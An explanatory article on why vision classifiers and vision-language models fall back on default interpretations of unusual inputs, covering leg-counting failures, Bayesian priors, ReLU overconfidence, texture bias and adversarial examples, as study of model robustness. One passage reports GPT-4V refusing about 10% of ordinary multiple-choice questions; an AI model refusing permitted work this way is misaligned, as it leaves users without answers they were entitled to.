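# Default interpretations of unusual inputs in learned perception systems

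## What is a default interpretation, and when is it a mistake?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. If asked how many legs a dog has in a picture of a five-legged dog, such a model will often answer four. Four is correct for nearly every real dog, but it is wrong here, and the answer gives no sign that the picture was unusual. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on questions of this kind. The models made no errors on ordinary animals but almost never counted correctly when an animal had an extra leg. Newer models do better on the same tests, though not on every picture. In *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B was given a picture of a five-legged wolf and answered four in all ten runs. In one run, its written reasoning described "a normal walking dog/canine".

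Four legs is the model's *default interpretation* of the picture. A default interpretation is the one a system gives when nothing pushes it towards another, and it is usually the one most common in the system's training data. Five legs is an *alternative interpretation*, meaning one that the input also supports, whether or not the system reports it. *Suppression* is the absence of a supported alternative from the output, whatever the cause. Something inside the system may have inhibited the alternative, or the system may never have registered the fifth leg.

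A default can be correct, as when the same model answers "four" for an ordinary dog, perhaps through the same process. Even for an odd picture, the default can be the most sensible guess available. Judging when it is starts with what a picture can and cannot show.

### Why a perceiver needs expectations

A photograph flattens a three-dimensional scene into two dimensions. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, sets out the standard argument that computing the image from the scene is a solved problem, but recovering the scene from the image has no unique solution, because infinitely many scenes could have produced it. The perceiver therefore needs a *prior*, meaning what it expects before it weighs the evidence in the present input. *Filling-In and Suppression of Visual Perception from Context* gives the example of a white L-shaped patch next to a grey square. The patch could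 be an L-shaped piece of card, but people see a white square with a grey one in front of it. Similarly, five leg shapes under one body could belong to a dog with five legs, or to an ordinary dog with a second dog standing behind it.

The hollow mask is the best-known human case. When people look into the back of a mask, the nose points away from them, but many see a normal face with the nose pointing towards them. The psychologist Richard Gregory argues that this happens because faces are very rarely hollow. In *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, Gregory (1997) writes that the illusion persists despite contrary shading, contrary depth signals from the two eyes, and the viewer's knowledge that the mask is hollow. It ends when the viewer comes within about a metre and the depth signals override it.

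There is some dispute over which expectation causes the hollow-face illusion. Most objects bulge outwards, so a general preference for convex shapes might be enough, without any knowledge of faces. Hill and Johnston (2007), in *The hollow-face illusion*, ran six experiments and concluded that a convexity preference resolves the ambiguous image, but that the effect is much stronger when the object is familiar, upright, and has its usual shading and colouring.

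Evidence against a default interpretation can affect behaviour even when it doesn't change what people report seeing. In *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012) showed a computer-generated mask to 23 young adults through stereo glasses. Twelve of them reported a nose pointing towards them on more than half of the trials with a hollow mask, so the illusion is far from universal. Nine of the twelve gave usable eye recordings, and they reported a forward-pointing nose about as often for the hollow mask (94% of trials) as for the normal one (95%). Their eyes turned inwards for both masks, as they would for a near object, but did so later and only about half as far for the hollow one, so the depth signals still affected how their eyes moved.

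Warren rejects the standard argument that images are too ambiguous to interpret without a prior. If they were that ambiguous, he argues, no visual system could have got started, because the knowledge for interpreting images would have had to come from somewhere other than perception. Following the psychologist James Gibson, he holds that within an animal's normal surroundings, some pattern in the input specifies each property the animal perceives. He gives the example of an African fish that senses nearby objects through distortions in its own electric field. The fish judges distance from the ratio between the steepness and the height of the electric "shadow" on its skin, which works for most objects whatever their size, shape or material. It fails for perfect metal spheres, which are rare where the fish lives. A sphere at 3 centimetres produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5, so the fish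 misjudges the sphere's distance.

The fish can be described as having a belief about its surroundings or as being tuned to them by evolution (Warren prefers the second). Either way, it has a default that works because exceptions are rare and fails when one occurs.

### How a picture becomes a single answer

The simplest artificial perceiver is an image classifier. It has a fixed list of labels, and for each image it computes one raw score, or *logit*, per label. A function with the name softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one:

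probability of label *i* = exp(logit *i*) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all labels

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their labels' probabilities. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example where the logit for "chicken" is 1.2 higher than the logit for "cat", which makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable (0.69 against 0.21).

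A vision-language model can give more varied answers and takes more steps to produce them. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design. A *vision encoder* turns the image into a sequence of image tokens, each a list of numbers representing part of the image. A projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating radiology reports, explains that at each step the model computes probabilities for the next token given the image, the question and everything it has written so far.

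These systems can learn expectations from both images and text. Training on images teaches them what dogs look like. Many of them also start from a language model trained only on text, and Vo and colleagues point out that text alone is enough to teach a model that chickens have two legs.

The last step throws a good deal away. If a model always writes the most probable token, it prints "four" when the probability of five legs is 49%, and it prints "four" when that probability is one in a million. (A model that draws its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would at least print "five" now and then in the first case.)

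### Bayes' rule and the fifth leg

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with evidence. Its odds form is the easiest to use. For a picture that shows either four legs or five:

P(five | image) ÷ P(four | image) = [P(five) ÷ P(four)] × [P(image | five) ÷ P(image | four)]

The left side is the odds of five legs given the image. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds. The second is the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely this image would be if it showed five legs than if it showed four.

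Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Suppose also that the evidence in the image favours five legs by 1,000 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 10, so the probability of five legs is only about 9%.

| Pictures with five legs | Evidence for five | Odds of five afterwards | Probability of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 | about 1 to 10 | about 9% |
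| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 to 1 | about 10 to 1 | about 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

People tend to find the first row hard to believe, but counting cases helps. Suppose 100 of a million dog pictures show five legs, and all 100 give the impression of a fifth leg. Suppose one in a thousand of the rest also gives that impression, because of tails, shadows or other dogs in the background, which adds about 1,000 false impressions. A system that answers "five" whenever it gets the impression will be wrong about 1,000 times, while one that always answers "four" will be wrong 100 times. A strong prior is therefore rational when oddities are rare. On these numbers, "four" remains the better answer until the evidence for five passes roughly 10,000 to 1.

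This counts all errors as equally bad. If missing a fifth leg were more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, a 9% chance would justify raising the alarm. Nobody is likely to weigh the errors that way for a dog's leg, but it could be reasonable for an obstacle on a road.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of prior odds and evidence into an addition. The difference between two logits is also a logarithm of odds, so a model's output contains only the sum of the prior and the evidence. A low score for "five" might come from a blurry picture or from a strong prior against it, and an observer cannot determine which from the score alone.

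### Three things "four" can mean

Given the numbers in the first row of the table, "four" is the best guess. It will be wrong for about one in eleven such pictures, whereas "five" would be wrong for the other ten.

In the second row, "four" is a mistake. The evidence is strong enough to overturn the prior, so a system that still answers "four" has given the prior too much weight relative to the evidence. This can happen in at least two ways. The system may treat five-legged dogs as a thousand times rarer than they are, at one in ten million, which gives a probability of about 1% that the dog has five legs. Or its prior may be right, but it may discount the evidence. If it counts the logarithm of the evidence at half its proper value, 100,000 to 1 shrinks to about 316 to 1, and the probability of five legs falls from 91% to about 3%.

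Models seem to weight evidence unevenly. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, asked four open models questions for which a text passage and an image supported different answers, such as a passage about a grey sky and a photograph of a blue one. They measured each model's preference between the two answers with neither source, with each source alone, and with both. The first measurement gives the prior, and subtracting it from the single-source measurements gives the strength of each source's evidence. Adding the prior and the evidence, as Bayes' rule prescribes when the two sources are independent, accounted for 48% to 72% of the variation in the models' combined preferences. Giving each source its own fixed weight raised that to between 69% and 86%. The experiment supports the idea of misweighting, but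 it doesn't measure how far models lean towards their defaults, because the images conflicted with passages rather than with general knowledge, such as the fact that dogs have four legs.

The third row raises a problem with tests. If half the pictures in a test show altered animals, the prior odds of seeing one are even, instead of the usual 1 in 10,000. A model that hasn't been told this and keeps the usual prior will turn evidence of 1,000 to 1 in favor of alteration into a probability of 9%, when the correct figure for the test is 99.9%. It is debatable whether the model has made a mistake or the test is unfair.

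The excuse is weak for the pictures in question. Vo and colleagues checked their altered animals by hand and kept only those with three or five clearly visible legs. They also asked a neutral question ("Count the legs of this animal"). Anyone who counts the legs in a sharp picture one at a time will very rarely count five when there are four, so the evidence in such a picture is far stronger than 1,000 to 1 and should outweigh even a very sceptical prior. The excuse is better when the picture is small or blurred, or when the system extracts little from a good picture, although in the second case the problem still exists at an earlier stage.

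Hiding an alternative is a separate fault from guessing badly, and a system can do it even when its guess is rational. If the alternative has a 9% chance of being right, "four" is still the best single answer, but someone who receives only the word "four" can't tell this picture from one where the chance is one in a million. An answer that listed every remote possibility would be useless. How likely an alternative must be before it deserves a mention depends on how much harm missing it would do.

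### Where the alternative can be lost

Between the fifth leg in the picture and the "four" in the answer, there are four places where the alternative can drop out.

The system may never encode the extra leg. An encoder has a limited number of image tokens, and if one token covers more of the picture than a leg does, two legs can be encoded as one. Later stages then work from a description that fits a four-legged animal, and may process it without error. This seems to have happened with the five-legged wolf. Its legs took up 36 image tokens. After Zhang and colleagues changed the model so that the legs took up 910, it answered "five" in all five runs.

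In other cases, the system encodes the alternative, but the prior outweighs it. Zhang and colleagues also tested a picture of an Audi whose badge had five rings instead of the usual four. Given a finer view of the badge, the model still answered four in all five runs. When they edited the model's weights so that it counted what was visible instead of supplying the usual number, it answered five in two out of three runs. They selected their cases largely from questions that their full method had repaired, so the wolf and the badge illustrate two kinds of failure but don't show how common either is.

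Vo and colleagues found evidence of the same kind of loss. A simple classifier trained on the output of vision encoders could identify the number of legs with 95% accuracy. That accuracy does not settle whether the default is irrational. If the choice is between two equally likely counts, 95% accuracy amounts to evidence of about 20 to 1, and a prior of one in 10,000 for the unusual count should outweigh it.

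In the third case, the alternative is available at the end of the computation, but the answer omits it. For example, a model might assign a 9% probability to five legs and print only "four". The alternative can also appear in written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues quote a run on a picture of a sports shoe with four stripes, where the brand has three. The model's reasoning includes the possibility that the image shows four stripes, but it concludes that there are three. A user who received only the final number would not see that possibility.

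Last, the output format may not allow the system to report it. A classifier whose labels include "dog" and "wolf" will label the five-legged animal correctly, but its logits cannot convey that the animal has an extra leg. Similarly, a system asked for a single number cannot answer "four, or possibly five".

A wrong answer can have more than one of these causes. On the striped shoe, the unedited model was right in two of ten runs. It was right in three of five runs with only the finer view, two of three with only the counting edit, and all seven with both.

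## What do image classifiers do with things they were not trained on?

An image classifier can output only the labels on its list. Most of the networks in this section were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with no category for "none of these". When a picture shows something outside those categories, softmax still divides 100% of the probability among the 1,000 labels, and the network outputs the label with the largest share.

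Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "dog" and "cat", and someone shows it a toaster. Neither label fits, so both logits may be low, say −2 for dog and −5 for cat. Softmax uses only the difference between them, which is 3, and gives "dog" a probability of 95%. A photograph of a real dog with logits of 12 and 9 would also get 95%. The figure means that dog is about 20 times as probable as cat if the picture shows one or the other, and with a toaster that condition fails. The low level of both logits might have hinted at the problem, but softmax discards it. (It would be an unreliable hint anyway, because standard training depends only on the differences between logits and leaves their overall level free to drift.)

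A designer could have the system reject any picture it classifies with low confidence, but this works only if the system is less confident on unfamiliar pictures.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

In networks built from ReLU units, which are common, confidence eventually rises instead, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive numbers through unchanged (it is "on") and replaces negative ones with zero (it is "off"). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region, and any such network has a finite number of regions.

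Multiplying every pixel value in a picture by a growing factor moves the picture along a straight path, and some units switch on or off as it moves. Each region is convex, so the path cannot return to a region it has left, and the number of regions is finite. Beyond some factor, the picture must therefore stay in one region. Each logit is then a constant plus a part that grows in proportion to the factor. The fastest-growing logit exceeds the others by an ever larger margin, so its label's probability approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every starting picture, provided that no two labels have identical weights in the final region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking that condition.

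Suppose there are two classes, and in the final region the dog logit is 2 × factor + 1 and the cat logit is factor + 1.5. The dog logit minus the cat logit is then factor − 0.5.

| Factor | Logit for dog | Logit for cat | Difference | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 11 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 21 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 99.99% |

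The picture at the bottom of the table is the one at the top with every pixel value multiplied by ten, so it contains no new evidence of a dog. A perceiver that followed Bayes' rule and had no usable evidence would fall back on its prior and spread its probability over many labels. The ReLU network instead puts nearly all its probability on the label whose score rises fastest as the pixel values are scaled up, which may not be a common label in the training data.

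A standard way to reduce a network's overconfidence is to divide all its logits by a fixed number before applying softmax, but this only delays the effect. With a divisor of 2, the probability at a factor of 10 drops to 99.1%, but it is back to 99.99% at a factor of 20.

Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance between the input and stored training examples. When an input is far from every stored example, all the logits are close to zero, so a network with ten labels gives each label a probability of about 10%.

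The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and cannot be scaled up forever, but the same construction still works on them fairly well. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network gave some label 99.9% confidence. Across networks trained on four standard collections of small images, the median factor needed ranged from 1.5 to 28.1. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. In each of the four networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

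In tests with unscaled images, a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average top confidence of 95% on new pictures of those things, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise. A network trained on handwritten digits did better, dropping from 99% on digits to 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on noise. Confidence tended to fall on unfamiliar images, but it stayed well above the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty among ten labels in both networks.

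### Static, strange poses and unfamiliar places

Several years before that proof, researchers had found that image classifiers could give confident labels to meaningless pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate such pictures for AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier. For each of the 1,000 labels, a program stored the image that had scored highest so far. At each step, it randomly altered one stored image and saved the result under every label where it scored higher than the current image.

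One version of the program altered pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. After 20,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence across labels was 21.59%, although its confidence reached at least 99% for 45 labels. Another version built images from mathematical functions that tend to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence for these images was 88.11%, similar to that for natural photographs.

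People could not recognise the patterned images, but many contained a fragment of the object the network identified. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange on blue. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network had learned what separates one label from the others, without learning what the whole object looks like. If only baseballs in ImageNet have red stitching on white, that pattern is enough for the network to choose the label. The set of images that a classifier labels "baseball" can then be much larger than the set that shows baseballs.

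*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* tested whether classifiers would be harder to fool if they had an extra label for meaningless pictures. An image classifier was retrained with 9,000 patterned images, made by an evolutionary program, under a 1,001st label. Its median confidence on a new set of images evolved to fool it was 11.7%, down from 88.1% before retraining. But it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of image generator under the new label, so it had learned to detect the generator's style more than the absence of a familiar object. Retraining did not protect a network that read handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, the program could still produce unrecognisable images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

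A search that keeps the highest-scoring images proves, as a deliberate attack does, that such images exist, but it doesn't estimate how often a camera would capture one. Later experiments used objects and places that cameras do capture in practice.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered the 30 best of about 100 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects on a plain background. From ordinary viewpoints, the classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the pictures correctly, a little better than its score on ImageNet photographs. With random rotations and positions, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Turning a correctly labelled object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could produce an error. The classifier did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

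The 3.09% figure exaggerates the everyday problem. Real fire engines are rarely upside down, and many of the random positions put the object far from the camera, so it looked small. The network also tended to be less confident when it was wrong (a median probability of 0.21, against 0.41 when it was right), so a confidence threshold would have caught many of the errors, though it would have missed many others. Even counting only errors made with at least 70% confidence, the 30 objects received 797 different labels. Alcorn and colleagues also found that the network misclassified some photographs of real objects in odd poses, such as overturned school buses. Training on the misclassified poses did little to improve accuracy on other 3D models of the same kinds of object.

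An unfamiliar setting can also cause errors. In an example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one picture of a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but no animal. For another, the closest label was "mammal".

Those are only a few photographs, so Beery and colleagues built a proper test from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each camera barely changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. They trained a classifier on images of 15 classes of animal from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at those locations and from nine new locations in the same region.

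| What the classifier received | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping out most of the background roughly halved the errors at both familiar and new locations. The error rate at new locations was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also varied between locations. The mix of species was similar, so it is an unlikely cause. At new locations, performance dropped much less for locating an animal in the picture than for naming it.

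The classifier made some of its errors with high confidence. It labelled a bobcat in an unusual pose at a new location a raccoon, with 84% confidence. Training on all of the available images from the old locations, rather than half of them, raised its accuracy on cropped pictures from new locations only from 83.0% to 83.4%. Researchers still use the collection to test how well models work in new places. *WildIng* (2026), a paper on wildlife recognition, pairs it with pictures from the Serengeti to test whether a model still works on a different continent.

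### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures with two defensible labels to find out which one classifiers prefer. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface texture of another, to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Four ImageNet networks had correctly labelled all the original objects and textures, so if a network failed to answer "cat", it was not because it couldn't recognise that cat in an ordinary photograph.

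The test had 1,280 of these pictures in 16 categories. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and clicked on a category. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks' 1,000 labels were grouped into the same 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues then counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated what share of these matched the shape:

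shape share = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

For people the share was 95.9%. For the four networks it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

The probabilities for the elephant-skinned cat are a clear case of suppression. One of the four networks, ResNet-50, gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan. That leaves about 0.1% for the other 997 labels, including every kind of cat. Even someone who read the full list of probabilities would have little reason to suspect a cat.

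It is debatable whether "elephant" is a mistake here, since the picture does contain elephant skin and there is support for both answers. The test shows that people and these networks have different defaults.

The networks' default makes sense given their training, which didn't require them to learn shapes because local texture was enough to do well. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of most objects. The correct label was still among its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

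To check this, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape share was 81%, against 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. The default therefore came mostly from the training pictures. Training only on repainted pictures reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76% to 60%, but a network trained on both kinds, then on ordinary photographs alone, scored slightly higher than the original.

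### Adding language

The networks in that test produced only labels. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the same pictures to vision-language models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025). In one version of the task, the model had to pick one of the 16 categories by letter. In another, it wrote a short caption, which a second program matched to the best-fitting category.

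| Who or what answered | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 81% |
| Vision-language models, picking a category | 53% to 74% |
| CLIP, a vision encoder that many of those models use | about 60% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary photographs | 22% |

Most of the vision-language models therefore tend to classify by shape, though much less consistently than people do. Captions gave similar results on average, so this tendency does not depend on making the models choose from a list. Some captions were vague, however, and described the picture without naming any of the 16 categories. Unlike a plain classifier, a language model can also decline to choose. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, refused to answer about 10% of the multiple-choice questions, while every other model refused fewer than 1%.

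Instructions could shift the preference somewhat. By rewording the question, Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape share of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two objects. In most models, rewording increased texture answers more easily than shape answers. No wording completely reversed a model's preference, and instructions did not completely reverse people's preference either. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and name the texture, the participants' shape share fell only to about 70%.

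Because the wording of the prompt affects the answer, information about both shape and texture must reach the language model, but the answers reflect little of it. In the three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could examine, confidence in the shape answer and in the texture answer was almost always close to either zero or one. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an open model, the top two answers were the shape and the texture only 17.7% of the time.

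### When only the outline is left

In September 2026, the journal *iScience* published a much larger comparison by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University. They tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, describes the three main ways the images were altered. Some were solid black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In others, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the details but destroyed the overall shape.

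None of the networks matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. They consistently did worse than people when only the overall shape was available. Networks trained on images and text together were generally closer to human performance, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

Poor performance on silhouettes is weak evidence that networks prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks do poorly on them, but pointed out that a network may fail because a black shape on a white background looks unlike its training photographs. A follow-up experiment in the *iScience* study is more informative because it gave the networks a texture to respond to. The researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animal or object easily, but most of the networks gave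 answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grille", "chain mail" or "nematode" for the outlines of cats and butterflies.

These networks labeled a cat made of crosses "crossword puzzle", which is a poor description but does reflect the crosses. A classifier has to give a single label, so it can't mention both the cat and the crosses as a person could.

### How much have size and data helped?

By 2026 the gap between networks and people had narrowed since 2018 but not closed. How a network was trained seems to explain more of the improvement than its size. In their review of earlier work, Gavrikov and colleagues report that vision transformers, a newer design than the networks in the 2018 test, rely more on shape, and that training them on images paired with text increases this reliance further. The only classifiers they knew of that reached human levels were built from image generators.

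In the paper's own results, a larger language model did not consistently increase reliance on shape. Among the LLaVA-NeXT models, which share a vision encoder, the 7-billion-parameter version relied on shape about as much as the encoder alone, and the 34-billion-parameter version relied on it slightly less. In the older LLaVA v1.5 series, the larger model relied on shape slightly more.

A high shape share can also make a network look better at recognizing shapes than it is. If a network classifies 10% of the conflict pictures by shape, none by texture, and the rest wrongly, its shape share is 100%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which the same 16 square patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network can tell the two apart only by using the arrangement. *When Models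 See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, May 2026) still starts from the premise that it is unsettled whether any current design perceives whole shapes as people do.

More data of the same kind would not remove the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described, because their theorem holds for ReLU networks of any size, trained on any number of images. The theorem does not cover vision transformers, which include operations that are not piecewise linear, so their behavior far from the training data has to be determined by experiment.

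The clearest sign that the gap between networks and humans is closing comes from the perception of three-dimensional shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, presented by bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa at a conference in May 2026, describes the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on 3D perception. These networks learned from sequences of images taken from several viewpoints, together with information about how the camera moved. ImageNet training uses separate photographs, so it gives a network no direct indication that two different views can show the same object.

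## How do adversarial inputs exploit a preferred interpretation?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a model answer wrongly. In the best-known kind, a change too small for people to notice alters the model's answer, so that it labels a picture of a dog as a cat, for example. In the reverse kind, someone alters a picture so that it shows something else, but the model's answer stays the same. This second kind is closer to a default interpretation. A model that says an ordinary dog and a five-legged dog both have four legs has failed to respond to a change that matters.

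In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call these *sensitivity* and *invariance* adversarial examples and give a formal condition for each. Let x be a picture that the model labels correctly and x* an altered version of it. Let f be the model's answer and O the true answer, which in practice means the answer people give. The change from x to x* must be no larger than a limit ε.

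| | Sensitivity example | Invariance example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) | stays the same: f(x*) = f(x) |
| True answer | stays the same: O(x*) = O(x) | changes: O(x*) ≠ O(x) |
| Size of the change | at most ε | at most ε |

Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways, such as the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any single pixel. An invariance example must also show something people can still name, so scribbling over a picture until nobody can read it doesn't count. With sensitivity examples, researchers usually assume that a change within the size limit doesn't change the true answer, but that can be false.

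*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) points out that the same error can be of either kind, depending on which image the input is compared with. Suppose a model reads a handwritten 5 as a 3. If someone made the 5 by redrawing a 3, the model missed a change that mattered. If someone made it by slightly altering another 5 that the model had read correctly, the model responded to a change that didn't matter.

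### Evidence that people cannot see

A change too small for people to see can alter a classifier's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this happens because training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see.

They define a feature as any function g that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that it averages zero. With two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

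useful: the average of y × g(x) is above zero

robustly useful: the average of the lowest value of y × g(x + δ), over all allowed changes δ, is above zero

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a small change to the picture can reverse the prediction. Suppose a faint pattern raises each of 10,000 pixel values by 1 unit in pictures of cats and lowers each by 1 unit in pictures of dogs. Ordinary differences between pictures shift each pixel independently by about 100 units, so nobody could see the pattern. A network that adds up all the values gets an average total of +10,000 for cats and −10,000 for dogs, with a random spread of about 10,000 (100 times the square root of 10,000). The sign of the total gives the right animal about 84% of the time. If someone lowers every pixel in the cat pictures by 2 units, people see no difference, but the sign indicates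 a dog about 84% of the time.

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues gave each photograph in a standard ten-class collection of small photographs a new label at random, then altered the image imperceptibly so that an ordinary network would assign that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained in the normal way.

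In a stricter version of the experiment, a fixed rule changed each old label to a new one, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would consistently give the wrong label. The new network still got 43.7% right, which is hard to explain unless the invisible changes carried real information about the classes. This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often misleads others, since networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar fragile patterns.

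Researchers have raised several objections. Gabriel Goh found that traces of visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version, although this does not help explain the 43.7%. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, but reply that fragile predictive patterns are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

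People can probably also see some of what the networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give. They did better than chance on most of the images.

If the account is right, a network that labels a dog "cat" may be responding to real evidence of a cat, but wrongly giving it more weight than the much plainer evidence of a dog.

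### What the logits leave out

Invariance examples arise when evidence has too little effect on the answer. Ordinary networks discard information at many layers, which makes it hard to determine exactly what information an answer ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by building an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts a picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits for the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and the rest have no effect on the answer. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 24.7% to 30.4% for the conventional networks they compared it with.

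Jacobsen and colleagues combined a reversible network's logits for one photograph with its unused outputs for another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. All 1,000 probabilities therefore matched those of the first photograph, so no one could detect the change by reading them. The researchers produced nearly the same effect in a conventional network, ResNet-152, by searching for suitable images, so the reversible design was not the cause.

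The network still contained the missing evidence. A second classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues trained on only the unused numbers did even better than the logits. They trace the problem to the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. Once a few clues are enough to predict the label, this objective does not train the network to use the others.

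In one experiment, researchers added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. A ResNet trained on these pictures made no errors on them. When the pixel was missing, the network's error rate was 73.8%, although the digit was just as easy to read. The classifiers in the previous section that relied on familiar backgrounds had a similar weakness.

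Jacobsen and colleagues also tried a different training objective. A second classifier learned to predict the label from the unused numbers, while the main network learned to prevent this, which pushed information about the label into the logits. This reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% when the giveaway pixel was missing, a large improvement but still a poor result for clearly legible digits.

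### Why resisting small changes can make things worse

The usual defence against sensitivity examples is *adversarial training*. At each step, a program searches for a small change to the input that makes the network misclassify it, and the network learns to give the original label anyway. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this can increase the number of invariance errors, because no simple measure of size separates the changes that matter from those that don't.

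In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Suppose 40 scattered specks would leave the same 3 easy to read. A designer wants the model to have a fixed tolerance, meaning it gives the same answer whenever no more than a certain number of pixels are changed.

| Tolerance | 3 redrawn as a 5 (20 pixels) | 3 with specks (40 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | model can answer 5 | specks may mislead the model |
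| 30 pixels | model must answer 3, which is wrong | specks may mislead the model |
| 50 pixels | model must answer 3, which is wrong | model must answer 3, which is right |

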